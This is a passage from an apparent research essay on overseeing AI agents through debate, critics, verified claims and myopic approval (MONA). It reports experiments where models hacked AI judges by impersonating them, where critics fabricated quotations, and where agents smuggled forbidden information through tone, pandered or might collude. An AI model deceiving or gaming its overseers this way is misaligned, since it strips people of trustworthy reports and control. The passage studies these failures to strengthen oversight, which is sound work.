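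Debate can also narrow a dispute over a long calculation to one small part of it. If the agent overstates the saving for a ninety-day summer, it must also overstate the saving for at least one half of the summer. The critic says which half, the agent splits that half in two, and after seven rounds they are arguing about a single day. Irving and colleagues describe this method for counting prime numbers and for simulations in which nothing is random. The method also requires a critic that can identify which half is wrong.

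Many forecasts rest on several weak pieces of evidence, and showing that one of them is weak shouldn't be enough to reject the plan. Irving and colleagues suggest that the players state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the player who made it overstated that confidence.

### DeepMind's training experiment

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most informative test so far of what a critic does during training. The Google DeepMind team trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, using reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen throughout, which could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly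 below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the experiment a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

A solver wrote a solution, and a critic argued against it. The same model played both roles with different instructions, and each role's private reasoning stayed hidden from the other and from the judge. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each solution. The solver's reward $r$ was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic received $1 - r$. The team used the correct answers only to measure the results.

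In the baseline, the solver faced the judge without a critic, which is close to approving an action based on the agent's justification alone. The solver's reward kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell. The judge also got worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained passages that impersonated the judge or a critic. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

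With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling. The peak was 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for a solver rewarded for verified correct answers. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge and verified answers. The gain of about two percentage points is modest. The plateau matters more, because a developer who lacks the answers can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training there.

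These figures come from three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with verified rewards. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. For stability, they cut the learning rate in debate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the solver. Some of the delay in hacking may therefore come from slower learning.

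The team then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline, and an extra turn in which the solver answered the critic slowed it further. That extra turn made the solver nearly as accurate as the one trained with a single critique and the normal judge. The extra turn did not help when the judge was normal.

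Simpler remedies did not protect the judge from a solver that was learning to persuade it. The solver hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions instead of assessing one. Requiring short numbered steps should have made the solutions easier to check, but accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell rapidly.

In a run on a fifth of the training problems, the solver's skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its skill at mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may have much the same weaknesses on every problem, while the mathematics needed differs from problem to problem. An agent could likewise learn to persuade its overseer on routine requests and then use the same tricks to get an unfamiliar action approved.

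### Critics that mislead the judge

The critic also learned to hack the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long texts. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post with the same title as the paper, report that the solver's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this, but they may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to judge hacking unless the designer restrains the players.

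Within the limits, the critic often pointed out steps that the solver had skipped. It also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often conceded. By the end it rarely did, because it received more reward when the judge rejected a solution. Against the weakened judge, it mostly made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

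Brown-Cohen and Kenton are willing to accept a critic that lies, because their aim is to train a good solver. At deployment they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the critic. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They regret that much of what the critic wrote was silly, with bold type, capital letters and demands that the judge rule against a "catastrophic" flaw. They also note that the critic has an advantage because it sees the solution before it replies.

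A lying critic does more harm at a deployment gate, because the overseer uses the critique to decide whether to approve a real action. A convincing false objection stops a good plan, and an overseer who met many such objections might also start to ignore true ones.

The results also cast some doubt on the idea that truth has a natural advantage, since a critic that can recognize correct solutions may still have trouble convincing the judge. In a further experiment, the team used the known answers to train a critic. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too noisy for the critic to learn from.

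### Why mathematics is the easier case

An overseer of unfamiliar actions has less information than this judge did. The judge could solve most of the problems alone and test an objection by redoing a calculation. Whether to approve an unfamiliar action may depend on a fact about the building that isn't in the written justification. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from plausible ones when no objective answer exists.

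Because the team had known answers, it could also tell whether its remedies worked. It saw accuracy collapse when critiques were too long, and could confirm that the word limits helped. Without known answers, a designer might notice that the critic was winning nearly every debate, but couldn't tell whether the critic was deceiving the judge or the agent was proposing only bad plans.

The experiment was harder than it had to be in one respect, because the judge scored only the final answer. A flawed derivation can still end in the right number, so finding a mistake in the reasoning did not settle the verdict. Overseers face the same problem when they judge actions. A critic may refute the agent's argument for a cooling plan that would in fact save money, and the overseer then has to decide whether the plan is bad or just badly explained.

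### Other experiments

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate in that work too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The problems were easier, and the model had nearly mastered them before training, which Kenton and colleagues think is why Wells and colleagues limited the length of the model's reasoning. Both experiments show that a solver can improve while its critic behaves badly, but they differ on whether the judge's verdicts remain reliable, which is what matters to an overseer who uses them to approve actions.

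Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by sampling many solutions and critiques and selecting those that did best with the judge. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the 28 questions covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised their win rate but lowered their accuracy. Adding a critique to each solution reversed the drop. Adding a rebuttal helped further on the programming questions and puzzles but hurt on the proofs. Selecting the strongest critiques made no measurable difference to average accuracy.

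This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiment. Early trials there with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline, and the team concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver. The most likely explanation is that selection only picks among answers the model already gives, whereas in training the model can learn a trick that defeats a frozen critic on every question. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method can't detect such tricks. A frozen critic may therefore be good enough to review actions before approval but too weak to train against.

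*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) comes closest to comparing justification with and without a critic. A stronger model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker model judged the solutions. The solver either argued for its solution unopposed or was joined by a critic, which said whether it agreed and why. The models had no training for these roles. On three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as they did without the critic. An explanation from the solver alone had made the judges more likely to accept its solutions, whether right or wrong.

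On the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. Those critics were no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judges often stopped checking once they had a critique to read. One judge verified the solution in 67 to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31% with one, when it tended to rely on the critique and summarise it instead. Where the critic did help, its opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds changed few verdicts. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that a critic helps when it recognises wrong solutions better than the judge and the judge keeps checking, and a designer can test for both conditions before deployment.

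Earlier experiments had given mixed results. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) recounts that debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about long stories they couldn't read. The paper's own longer debates helped when skilled people argued, but not when GPT-4 did. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) then showed that training the debaters could make judges more accurate. Elasky and colleagues note that the benefits in this line of work shrink when the judge can also read the story, so some of them came from debaters quoting passages the judge couldn't see.

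### Flaws neither player can find

Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* (2020) that, in debates between people about physics questions, a dishonest player can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither player can locate. The honest player knows the conclusion is false but can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Better judges and stricter word limits would not solve this problem.

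Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge product of smaller primes. A dishonest player can deny that it has prime factors by picking a number $X$ and arguing that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of those statements must be false, but an opponent could reliably identify which only if they could factor the number. They don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments of this form. The physics arguments were harder to tell from honest ones.

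A dishonest player can build a flawed argument without knowing where its error is. The player picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if their answer is wrong, then argues that the claim supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the player has probably collected enough false claims to prove almost anything, and each claim sounds like one an honest player would make.

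In debate, the judge can't tell a long dishonest argument from an equally long honest one if almost every step in the dishonest argument is correct. If one step in a thousand is wrong, a judge who checks twenty at random will miss the error 98% of the time. A dishonest critic can also attack a sound argument by claiming that it must contain an error somewhere.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the players to find a single flaw, or robust enough that it fails only if it has many. They believe that many important decisions have no argument that meets either condition. The original case for the cold-store plan is small, since it depends on a tariff, a rate of warming and a few risks. If the agent instead simulated the whole summer hour by hour, the argument would be too large for the critic to say which half of the summer was wrong.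 Requiring a justification without a critic doesn't avoid the problem, because the overseer would face the same thousand steps with no one to warn of an error.

### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a form of debate that no longer requires the critic to find the flaw. As Guan and Hou (2026) describe it in *When Debate Fails*, a prover breaks its claim into smaller claims, and an estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks the claim whose probability it judges to be most wrong, and they repeat the process on that claim until they reach one simple enough to check.

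Suppose an argument has a hundred steps, all of which must be right, and the estimator suspects an error but can't find it. It can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the whole argument then has a chance of

$$0.99^{100} \approx 37\%,$$

so the estimator can doubt the conclusion without naming a culprit. A dishonest prover could profit by pointing to a step where the estimate is badly wrong, but it doesn't know where the error is either.

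The theory's guarantee that honesty is a winning strategy covers only stable arguments, in which small changes to the estimates don't change the conclusion. The hundred-step chain is not stable, because if the estimator gave each step a 99.9% chance of being right, the whole argument would have only about a 90% chance. An honest agent whose plan depends on such a chain therefore has no guarantee of winning approval. It would do better with several independent reasons, so that the plan would still be good if one of them failed.

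Guan and Hou were the first to try training language models to play this game. They used questions about long texts and a one-billion-parameter model for both players. The estimator learned from correct verdicts supplied by stronger models. Training did not make the players more truthful. They exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into play that conveyed nothing useful. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can learn, and say the small model is not the whole explanation. But even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability, so the experiment is weak evidence about what capable models would do.

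### True but slanted arguments

A debate can also end in the right verdict and still mislead the overseer about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that a player can usually win with many different sets of true statements and may choose among them for reasons of its own. In their mathematical model, a player slants its reports too slightly to affect the verdict. Each slant conveys almost no information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The cold-store agent could win approval for a good plan with examples that all make one supplier's compressors look unreliable, and a critic rewarded for changing the verdict would have no reason to object.

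### When a critic earns its cost

The agent's justification is enough on its own if it rests on a few claims that the overseer can look up and if nothing the agent left out could do much harm. For the one-hour trial shutdown, a critic would mostly give the overseer more to read. A critic also helps little if it knows no more than the overseer, and it can do harm if the overseer stops checking after receiving a critique.

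A critic is most useful when the danger is something the agent didn't mention, as with the Friday lorry. For a rough estimate of its value, suppose that half of all proposals are bad and that a critic lowers the approval rate for those by eight percentage points without lowering it for good ones. An effect of that size is within the range that Elasky and colleagues found where critics helped. Out of 1,000 proposals, the critic would prevent 40 bad approvals, so it would be worth using if a bad approval cost more than 25 times as much as a critique. If only one proposal in a hundred were bad, a bad approval would have to cost more than 1,250 times as much. A thawed warehouse would easily cost that much, but a badly chosen light setting in the office probably wouldn't cost even 25 times as much as a critique.

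The case for a critic is stronger in training than at an approval gate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that a single model hacked the AI judge in every set-up they tried, so an agent trained on its justifications for long enough will probably do the same. During training, the critic should therefore keep learning along with the agent, under a limit on how much it can write. At a gate, a single critique from an unchanging critic may be enough, as long as the overseer checks the critic's claims as carefully as the agent's. In both cases, the critic and the agent must be opponents. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that if the models are already misaligned, they could easily collude to fool the judge, and a critic that has come to share the agent's aims would have good reason to report no problems.

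## Which claims can be checked

An agent and a critic each have a stake in a particular verdict, so the overseer can't simply trust what either says. An explanation from an interested party deserves less weight the more often a bad proposal would come with an equally convincing one.

### What a convincing explanation is worth

Suppose 30% of the unfamiliar actions that the cold-store agent proposes are good. Carrying out a good one gains 1 unit and carrying out a bad one loses 2. If $p$ is the probability that a proposal is good, approving it is worth

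$$p - 2(1-p) = 3p - 2,$$

which is positive only if $p$ is above two thirds. With nothing else to go on, the manager should refuse everything.

Now the agent adds justifications, and the manager finds them convincing for 90% of good proposals and 60% of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a convincing proposal is good is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.27}{0.69} \approx 39\%.$$

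The manager should still refuse, because approving every proposal that sounded convincing would mean approving 27 good and 42 bad actions out of every 100 proposals, and losing 57 units.

Suppose the manager then checks the agent's claims, and only 10% of bad proposals remain convincing. The probability that a convincing proposal is good rises to $0.27/0.34$, or about 79%, which is enough for approval. Out of 100 proposals, the manager now approves 27 good ones and 7 bad ones and gains 13 units, compared with 30 for a perfect judge.

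In this example, good proposals have to convince the manager at least 4.7 times as often as bad ones. This ratio was 1.5 without checking and 9 with it. If an agent learns to make its bad proposals as convincing as its good ones, the ratio falls to 1 and the manager can't use its justifications to tell them apart. Checks can also be too strict. If they cut the share of good proposals that convince the manager from 90% to 50%, the ratio is still high enough at 5, but the gain shrinks from 13 units to 1.

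### Talk that costs nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the receiver can't verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a well-informed sender whose message influences a decision that affects both sides. In every equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its own strategy, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth. Under some further assumptions, the receiver does better the more the two sides want the same thing.

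A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives a simple version, in which each side's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and what that side wants, and the sender always wants a little more than the receiver. Suppose the best length for the afternoon shutdown is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 hours. Only the agent knows the best length, and it always wants an hour more. If the manager believed exact figures, the agent would add an hour to each one. The agent can credibly convey only whether the best length is above or below three hours, and the manager then picks the middle of that range, 6.5 or 1.5 hours. When the best length is exactly three hours, the agent wants four, which is equally far from both of those choices, so it has no reason to misreport. If the agent wanted 2.5 extra hours or more, it could convey nothing at all.

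The problem is worse when the agent wants approval whatever the plan is worth. According to the same lecture, such an agent must be indifferent between all the messages it sends in equilibrium. Every message must therefore have the same chance of approval, because otherwise the agent would always send the most successful one. If that chance were above zero, at least two thirds of the proposals behind each message would have to be good, but only 30% of all proposals are. The manager therefore refuses everything, as if the agent had said nothing.

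This is the outcome once both sides have fully adapted. Early in training, an agent may still be honest out of habit, so its explanations can be somewhat informative for a while. The judges in the JUPE experiment had not adapted either, which is why they believed explanations they had no reason to trust.

An agent's comparison of two plans can be more credible than its praise for one. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that a decision maker who knows an expert's preferences can correct for the expert's slant, so comparative statements are credible even if the expert is plainly biased. If the manager has already decided to approve one of two plans, and the agent earns the same reward for either, the agent gains nothing by misreporting which is better. But it also gains nothing by finding out which is better, so the manager is relying on whatever knowledge and habits of honesty the agent already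 has.

### Why an adviser who needs consent recommends what looks good

An adviser may distort its recommendations even if it agrees with the decision maker about which option is best. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) models an adviser and a decision maker who agree on the value of each project, but the adviser gets nothing if the decision maker rejects every project.

Their numerical example fits the cold store. Suppose solar panels would save either $1,000 or $7,000 a year and precooling either $4,000 or $6,000, with each figure equally likely. Only the agent knows the true figures. The manager can choose one of the two or spend the money on something else worth $5,250.

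If the agent always recommended the better project, a recommendation of panels would mean that they save 7. A recommendation of precooling would mean only that the panels save 1, so the manager would still expect precooling to save 5. The manager would accept the panels and turn down precooling, even though precooling saves more on average (5 against 4). The agent would then have a reason to recommend panels when they save 1 and precooling saves 4, because it prefers a saving of 1 to nothing.

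In Che and colleagues' equilibrium, the agent gives in to this temptation 40% of the time. The manager always accepts panels but accepts precooling only a quarter of the time, and ends up with 5.7 on average, compared with 6 from following honest recommendations. If the alternative use of the money were worth more than 5.5, no recommendation would persuade the manager.

The manager can reduce this pandering by committing to a cleverer decision rule, but cannot remove it. Whenever listening to the adviser leads to pandering, the manager does better to let the adviser decide outright, which in the example would give the manager the full 6. But that depends on the adviser caring which project is better, and an agent that is rewarded for getting approval cares only about which project the manager will accept.

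Requiring an agent to give convincing reasons affects which actions it proposes as well as how it describes them. The agent may leave out a valuable action that is hard to present convincingly, and the overseer won't discover the omission by reading the other justifications more closely.

### Facts the agent can hide but not forge

The agent's incentives change when the overseer can verify what it reports. *Good News and Bad News*, by Milgrom (1981), describes a salesman who can conceal information about a product but can't misreport it, perhaps because the buyer can test the product or the law forbids false advertising. According to *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, most theoretical work on communication assumes either this kind of verifiable disclosure or cheap talk. A real justification contains both verifiable claims and cheap talk.

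Milgrom proves that in his basic model the salesman reveals everything that matters to the buyer. A salesman with excellent test results will show them. The buyer infers that anyone who stays silent has something worse, so a salesman with merely good results has to show them too. The same reasoning applies to each lower level of results, until the buyer assumes the worst of anyone who stays silent. The buyer's strategy is to be extremely sceptical and treat any missing information as very unfavourable.

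The cold-store manager could adopt this rule by giving the agent a list of required evidence, including the temperature record from every sensor, and treating a missing record as a bad one. The rule works only if the manager can tell that something is missing. Milgrom points out that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." The manager can notice a missing sensor record, but may not know that a standing order brings a lorry every Friday, and so would not notice if the agent left it out. An overseer is especially likely not to know what should be on the list when the action is unfamiliar.

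The overseer may also lack the time to read everything. If the buyer can take in only $k$ facts, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the $k$ most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that every other fact is no better than the weakest one shown. If the agent may pick three of twelve sensors, the manager should assume that the other nine are at least as warm as the warmest of the three. It would be better still if the manager picked the sensors.

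Truthful statements can also be vague. Milgrom's buyer decides how much to buy, so the salesman gains from each improvement in quality. An overseer who says only yes or no leaves more room for vagueness. For example, an agent might truthfully say that a plan belongs to a group of 45, of which 30 are good and 15 bad. The manager gains 30 units from the good plans and loses 30 on the bad ones, so approving the whole group is just acceptable but brings no net gain. The manager can prevent this by asking for exact figures instead of accepting that the food will stay "within a safe range".

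### When the overseer can check only one claim

Checking takes time, so an overseer may have to choose which claim to verify. Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, study a speaker who always wants approval and a listener who can check only one of two facts. In one example, a job applicant describes two previous jobs to an employer who has time to interview only one former boss.

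Suppose a cooling plan is good only if electricity is cheap at night and the food near the doors stays cold. The agent claims both for every plan. Three kinds of plan are equally common: both claims are true, only the claim about electricity is true, or only the claim about the food is true. The manager has time for one check and could follow any of these rules:

- Refuse every plan, which is wrong only for the good one.
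- Always check the electricity price, which lets through the good plan and the bad plan with cheap electricity.
- Toss a coin to decide which claim to check, which lets through the good plan and each of the bad ones half the time.

Each rule makes one mistake on average across the three plans, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule can do better. When told that both claims are true, the manager must either refuse the good plan or check a claim that is also true of one of the bad plans. For any problem with two facts, the best rule errs at most a third of the time, which is the error rate in this example.

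The rules are equally good only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Suppose a bad approval does 2 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 1. Across the three plans, refusing everything does 1 unit of harm, and either way of checking does 2. In that case, the manager should refuse until there is time to check both claims.

The agent's statements help more when a strong point can make up for a weak one. Suppose a plan's savings come partly from cheap electricity and partly from running the compressors in cool night air. Each source is worth anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely, and the plan is good if the total is at least 1. If the manager ignores the agent, checks one source and approves the plan if that source is worth at least one half, the decision is wrong a quarter of the time. If instead the agent chooses a source and must prove that it is worth at least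 two thirds, the decision is wrong a sixth of the time, and no other rule does better. The agent helps by telling the manager which source to check, and the bar is higher because the agent will choose its strongest evidence.

Sometimes the manager should choose at random which claim to check. Suppose a plan has three safeguards, each with a 50% chance of working, and is acceptable if at least two work. The agent names two that it says work, and the manager tests one of them at random. This gives the wrong answer 3 times in 16, compared with 4 in 16 for the best rule without a random choice. The agent must name its two safeguards before it learns which one the manager will test.

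The listener in these models cannot punish a lie, but an overseer in training can, by lowering the score when a check exposes a false claim. Such a check is compatible with MONA as long as it takes place before approval and doesn't depend on the action's consequences.

### Sorting the cold-store justification

The cold-store justification contains claims of three kinds: facts on record, mechanisms that a cheap test can confirm, and forecasts.

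| Claim | Kind | What the manager can do before approving |
|---|---|---|
| Power costs a third as much at night as in the afternoon | Fact on record | Look up the electricity company's tariff |
| No lorries come between one and six | Fact on record | Read the delivery schedule |
| The store warms by just over a degree an hour | Mechanism | Run a one-hour trial shutdown |
| The compressors restart after a stop | Mechanism | Restart them after the trial |
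| The monthly bill falls by about 12% | Forecast | Check the calculation and its inputs |
| No food gets warmer than −19 °C all summer | Forecast | Compare with last summer's logs |

If the facts and mechanisms check out, the forecasts become more believable too, because they partly follow from them. For example, the predicted bill will be wrong if the tariff is wrong. But a forecast also assumes that nothing else important will change or go wrong, and the manager can't look that up.

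In the Bayesian example, suppose the 60% of bad proposals that convince the manager fall into three equal groups: those that get a recorded fact wrong, those that get a mechanism wrong, and those that get only the forecast wrong. If the manager checks only the recorded facts, the probability that a convincing proposal is good rises from 39% to 49%. If the manager also checks the mechanisms, it rises to 66%, just short of the two thirds needed for approval.

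These groups would not stay equal during training. An agent that loses reward for false facts and mechanisms will learn to get those right and to exaggerate in the forecast instead. If this made its bad proposals as convincing as before, the probability would fall back to 39%, even though every claim the manager could check was true.

### Typed claims and server records

A program can check claims about recorded facts for the overseer. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a gateway between an agent and its tools. The agent fills in a form with fixed fields for the purpose of the request, the tool it wants to use, the permissions it relies on, the size and target of the effect, the risk, and any untrusted text the request depends on. A server compares these claims with its own records, which do not come from the agent.

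The server denies an action if a claim contradicts an important record. If evidence is missing or uncertain, or if the action is high-risk, it sends the action for review. It allows an action only if everything matches. For amounts, it requires

$$b(x) \le b(e) \le b(C),$$

where $b(x)$ is the amount in the action itself, $b(e)$ the amount the agent declared and $b(C)$ the most that the user's request permits. If the manager permitted up to five hours without cooling and the agent declared four but submitted settings for six, the server would deny the action.

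The explanation can never widen what the agent may do. The final decision is the strictest of three:

$$d^* = \max\{d_0, d_E, d_X\}, \qquad \text{allow} < \text{review} < \text{deny}.$$

Here $d_0$ comes from the ordinary permission check, $d_E$ from the check of the explanation and $d_X$ from other controls on the action's effects. A false explanation can cause an otherwise allowed action to be denied, but even a perfect one can't override a denial. If a person later approves an action sent for review, the server has to check the current records again before the action goes ahead.

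Zhu and Wang tested the design on 136 invented scenarios, including 96 with a serious contradiction.

| What the system required | Serious contradictions allowed |
|---|---|
| Any non-empty explanation | 62.5% |
| A correctly completed form | 57.3% |
| A form that also matched the proposed action | 36.5% |
| A form that also matched the server's records | 0% |

The full system also sent for review all 32 scenarios with uncertain or incomplete evidence. It passed 232 further checks, including checks that adding a serious contradiction never made a decision more lenient.

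Zhu and Wang wrote the scenarios themselves and took the expected decisions from the same rules the program follows. The perfect score therefore shows that the program applies its rules correctly, but not that the rules would catch the false claims real agents make. The 62.5% doesn't measure persuasion, because nobody read the free-form explanations. The system accepted any text unless the action required review anyway, and five of the eight task types didn't.

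A small pilot tested whether language models can fill in the form. Four models each described 12 invented actions twice. Of the 88 attempts that got a response, 71 led to the expected decision. When the models tried again with feedback, 66 of 84 did, so feedback did not help. Two models were right every time, while a smaller one often produced forms that the program couldn't read. In 64 attempts involving actions that the server should deny, it never allowed one. The models had all the relevant facts in their instructions, and nobody had trained them to get past the server.

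The design's field for the expected effect covers what an action will touch and within what limits, but not whether the action is worth taking. The server couldn't check a forecast of the action's value anyway, because it has no record of future outcomes such as next month's electricity bill.

Its central safeguard also conflicts with the purpose of asking for a justification. If reasons can only make a decision stricter, they can't persuade an overseer to approve a good action that the overseer would otherwise refuse. A designer could combine the safeguard with justification by having the server decide whether the agent may ask for a shutdown at all and whether its recorded facts are right, while the manager judges whether the shutdown is worthwhile. Zhu and Wang warn that a verified explanation may make people more confident than they should be. A manager who sees that the server has confirmed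 the tariff may also trust the forecast beside it, so the display should mark any unchecked claims.

### Scoring forecasts by what happens

The obvious way to make forecasts honest is to wait and see whether they come true. Suppose the agent believes that a plan will save money with probability $p$ but states the probability as $f$. The overseer later charges a penalty equal to the square of the error, which is $(1-f)^2$ if the plan saves money and $f^2$ if it doesn't. The agent's expected penalty is

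$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2,$$

which is smallest when $f = p$. The agent does best by stating what it believes, and an eloquent argument doesn't help it.

Scoring an agent's forecasts against outcomes rewards accuracy, but it doesn't reward choosing good plans. If the penalty is the squared error of the forecast, even an honest agent expects a penalty of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to success. The expected penalty is 0.25 for a plan with an even chance of success and about 0.01 for a plan the agent is 99% sure will fail. An agent rewarded only for accuracy would therefore prefer the plan that is almost certain to fail. The overseer can prevent this by also rewarding good results, but the reward then depends even more on outcomes.

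An agent that keeps acting after its forecast can also make the forecast come true. If it predicted a 12% fall in the bill, it could leave the compressors off for longer and let the food get too warm. MONA removes the agent's incentive to control later events, and rewarding correct forecasts therefore restores that incentive.

Farquhar and colleagues saw multi-step hacking return when approval depended on outcomes, even though training still covered only one step at a time. In their loan experiment, where the agent was supposed to ignore nationality, they replaced the model that rated the agent's summaries with a frozen copy of the agent. The copy read each summary and decided on the loan, and the result of that decision served as the approval for the summary.

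The agent quickly learned to signal nationality through tone. The MONA agents had not done this when a model rated the summaries without seeing any outcome. Using a frozen copy stopped the agent from coordinating with its own future self, but the agent could still learn what swayed the copy. Tone could sway the copy without any shared code, since a gloomy summary is likely to put off any reader.

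Seeing outcomes can still help overseers resist persuasion. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to reduce sycophancy by showing overseers the simulated results of an AI's actions before they rate them. An overseer who sees the food thaw in a simulation will be harder to persuade with a confident argument. But Farquhar and colleagues think it safer for future superhuman models to keep outcomes out of the rating and address sycophancy in other ways, because feedback based on outcomes brings back multi-step hacking. Showing outcomes to an overseer of unfamiliar actions therefore makes the overseer harder to persuade but gives the agent a reason to set up later results.

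### The ranking of approval methods

Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of setting approval, roughly from safest to least safe. Methods lower on the list base approval more on what the agent achieves.

| | How the overseer sets approval | What this means for hacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts the result, assuming it will finish the task itself | Rewards only steps that would help the overseer, which restricts the agent most |
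| 2 | Predicts the result, assuming the agent will continue | Rewards only steps whose use the overseer can see |
| 3 | Asks a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market | May reward a hack that the predictor foresees but does not mention |
| 4 | Finishes the task itself, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | May reward a hack that the agent nudges the overseer into completing |
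| 5 | Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the result | Works much like ordinary reinforcement learning, but excludes hacks that rely on anything the simulator lacks |
| 6 | Lets the agent finish the task in reality and uses the result | Is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The main language-model experiments used the second method. The paper presents the loan experiment with the frozen copy as an example of how the fourth method fails. The order of the other methods rests on argument, and the paper leaves it to others to measure the whole range of methods in a realistic setting.

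A justification fits most naturally into the second method. Rewarding the agent based on whether its forecast matches the real electricity bill would belong near the bottom of the list.

### Compromises

A designer could let real rewards count for a short time and rely on approval for everything after that. Farquhar and colleagues propose a version of MONA in which an action gets credit for rewards over the next $M$ steps:

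$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r^I(s_j, a_j) + r^A(s_{i+M+1}, a_{i+M+1}).$$

The cold-store agent might get credit for the temperatures over the next hour and rely on the manager's forecast for the rest of the summer. The team tested horizons of different lengths in the grid world with the camera. A longer horizon generally improved performance but made hacking more likely. When they added noise to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well, but even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. The cold-store manager would have to guess the horizon at which hacking begins, which designers can see in a toy world.

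Small reversible trials, such as the one-hour shutdown, are more promising for unfamiliar actions. Suppose 95% of good plans and half of bad ones pass such a trial. In the example where checking facts and mechanisms left the manager 66% confident that the plan was good, a successful trial would raise that confidence to 79%.

Under MONA, training also gives the agent no reason to rig the trial to get the full plan approved, because the trial gets no credit for that later approval. This protection disappears if the designer treats the trial and the full plan as a single step. An agent with goals of its own might rig the trial anyway, so the manager should choose the day and use a sensor that the agent can't control. A trial can't reveal harm that takes a whole summer to build up. Neither Farquhar and colleagues nor Heath tested trials of this kind, so the benefit is a prediction from theory.

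The designer could also use outcomes to train only the overseer. The overseer would learn to make better forecasts by comparing its past ones with what happened, while the agent's reward would remain the overseer's forecast. In the closest experiment, Heath's, none of the short runs with a learned overseer brought back strong hacking, but the agents mostly failed at the task. Heath's overseer also had help that a real one would lack, because one of its two classifiers learned from examples that showed which behaviour was a hack.

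An overseer that learned only from measured results could learn to approve the hack. In the camera world, it would learn that blocking the camera tends to come before a double reward, and in the loan experiment, that a certain tone tends to come before a correct decision. The powerful predictor in the third method poses the same danger, except that here the overseer itself learns the bad forecast. To reduce the danger, the designer could train the overseer to predict things that people care about directly, such as the temperature of the food near the doors, and keep the overseer fixed while the agent trains. If the designer keeps updating the overseer with results the agent produced, the agent's actions can again influence its later rewards, only more slowly. Heath's experiment does not test any of this with written justifications or a realistic task.

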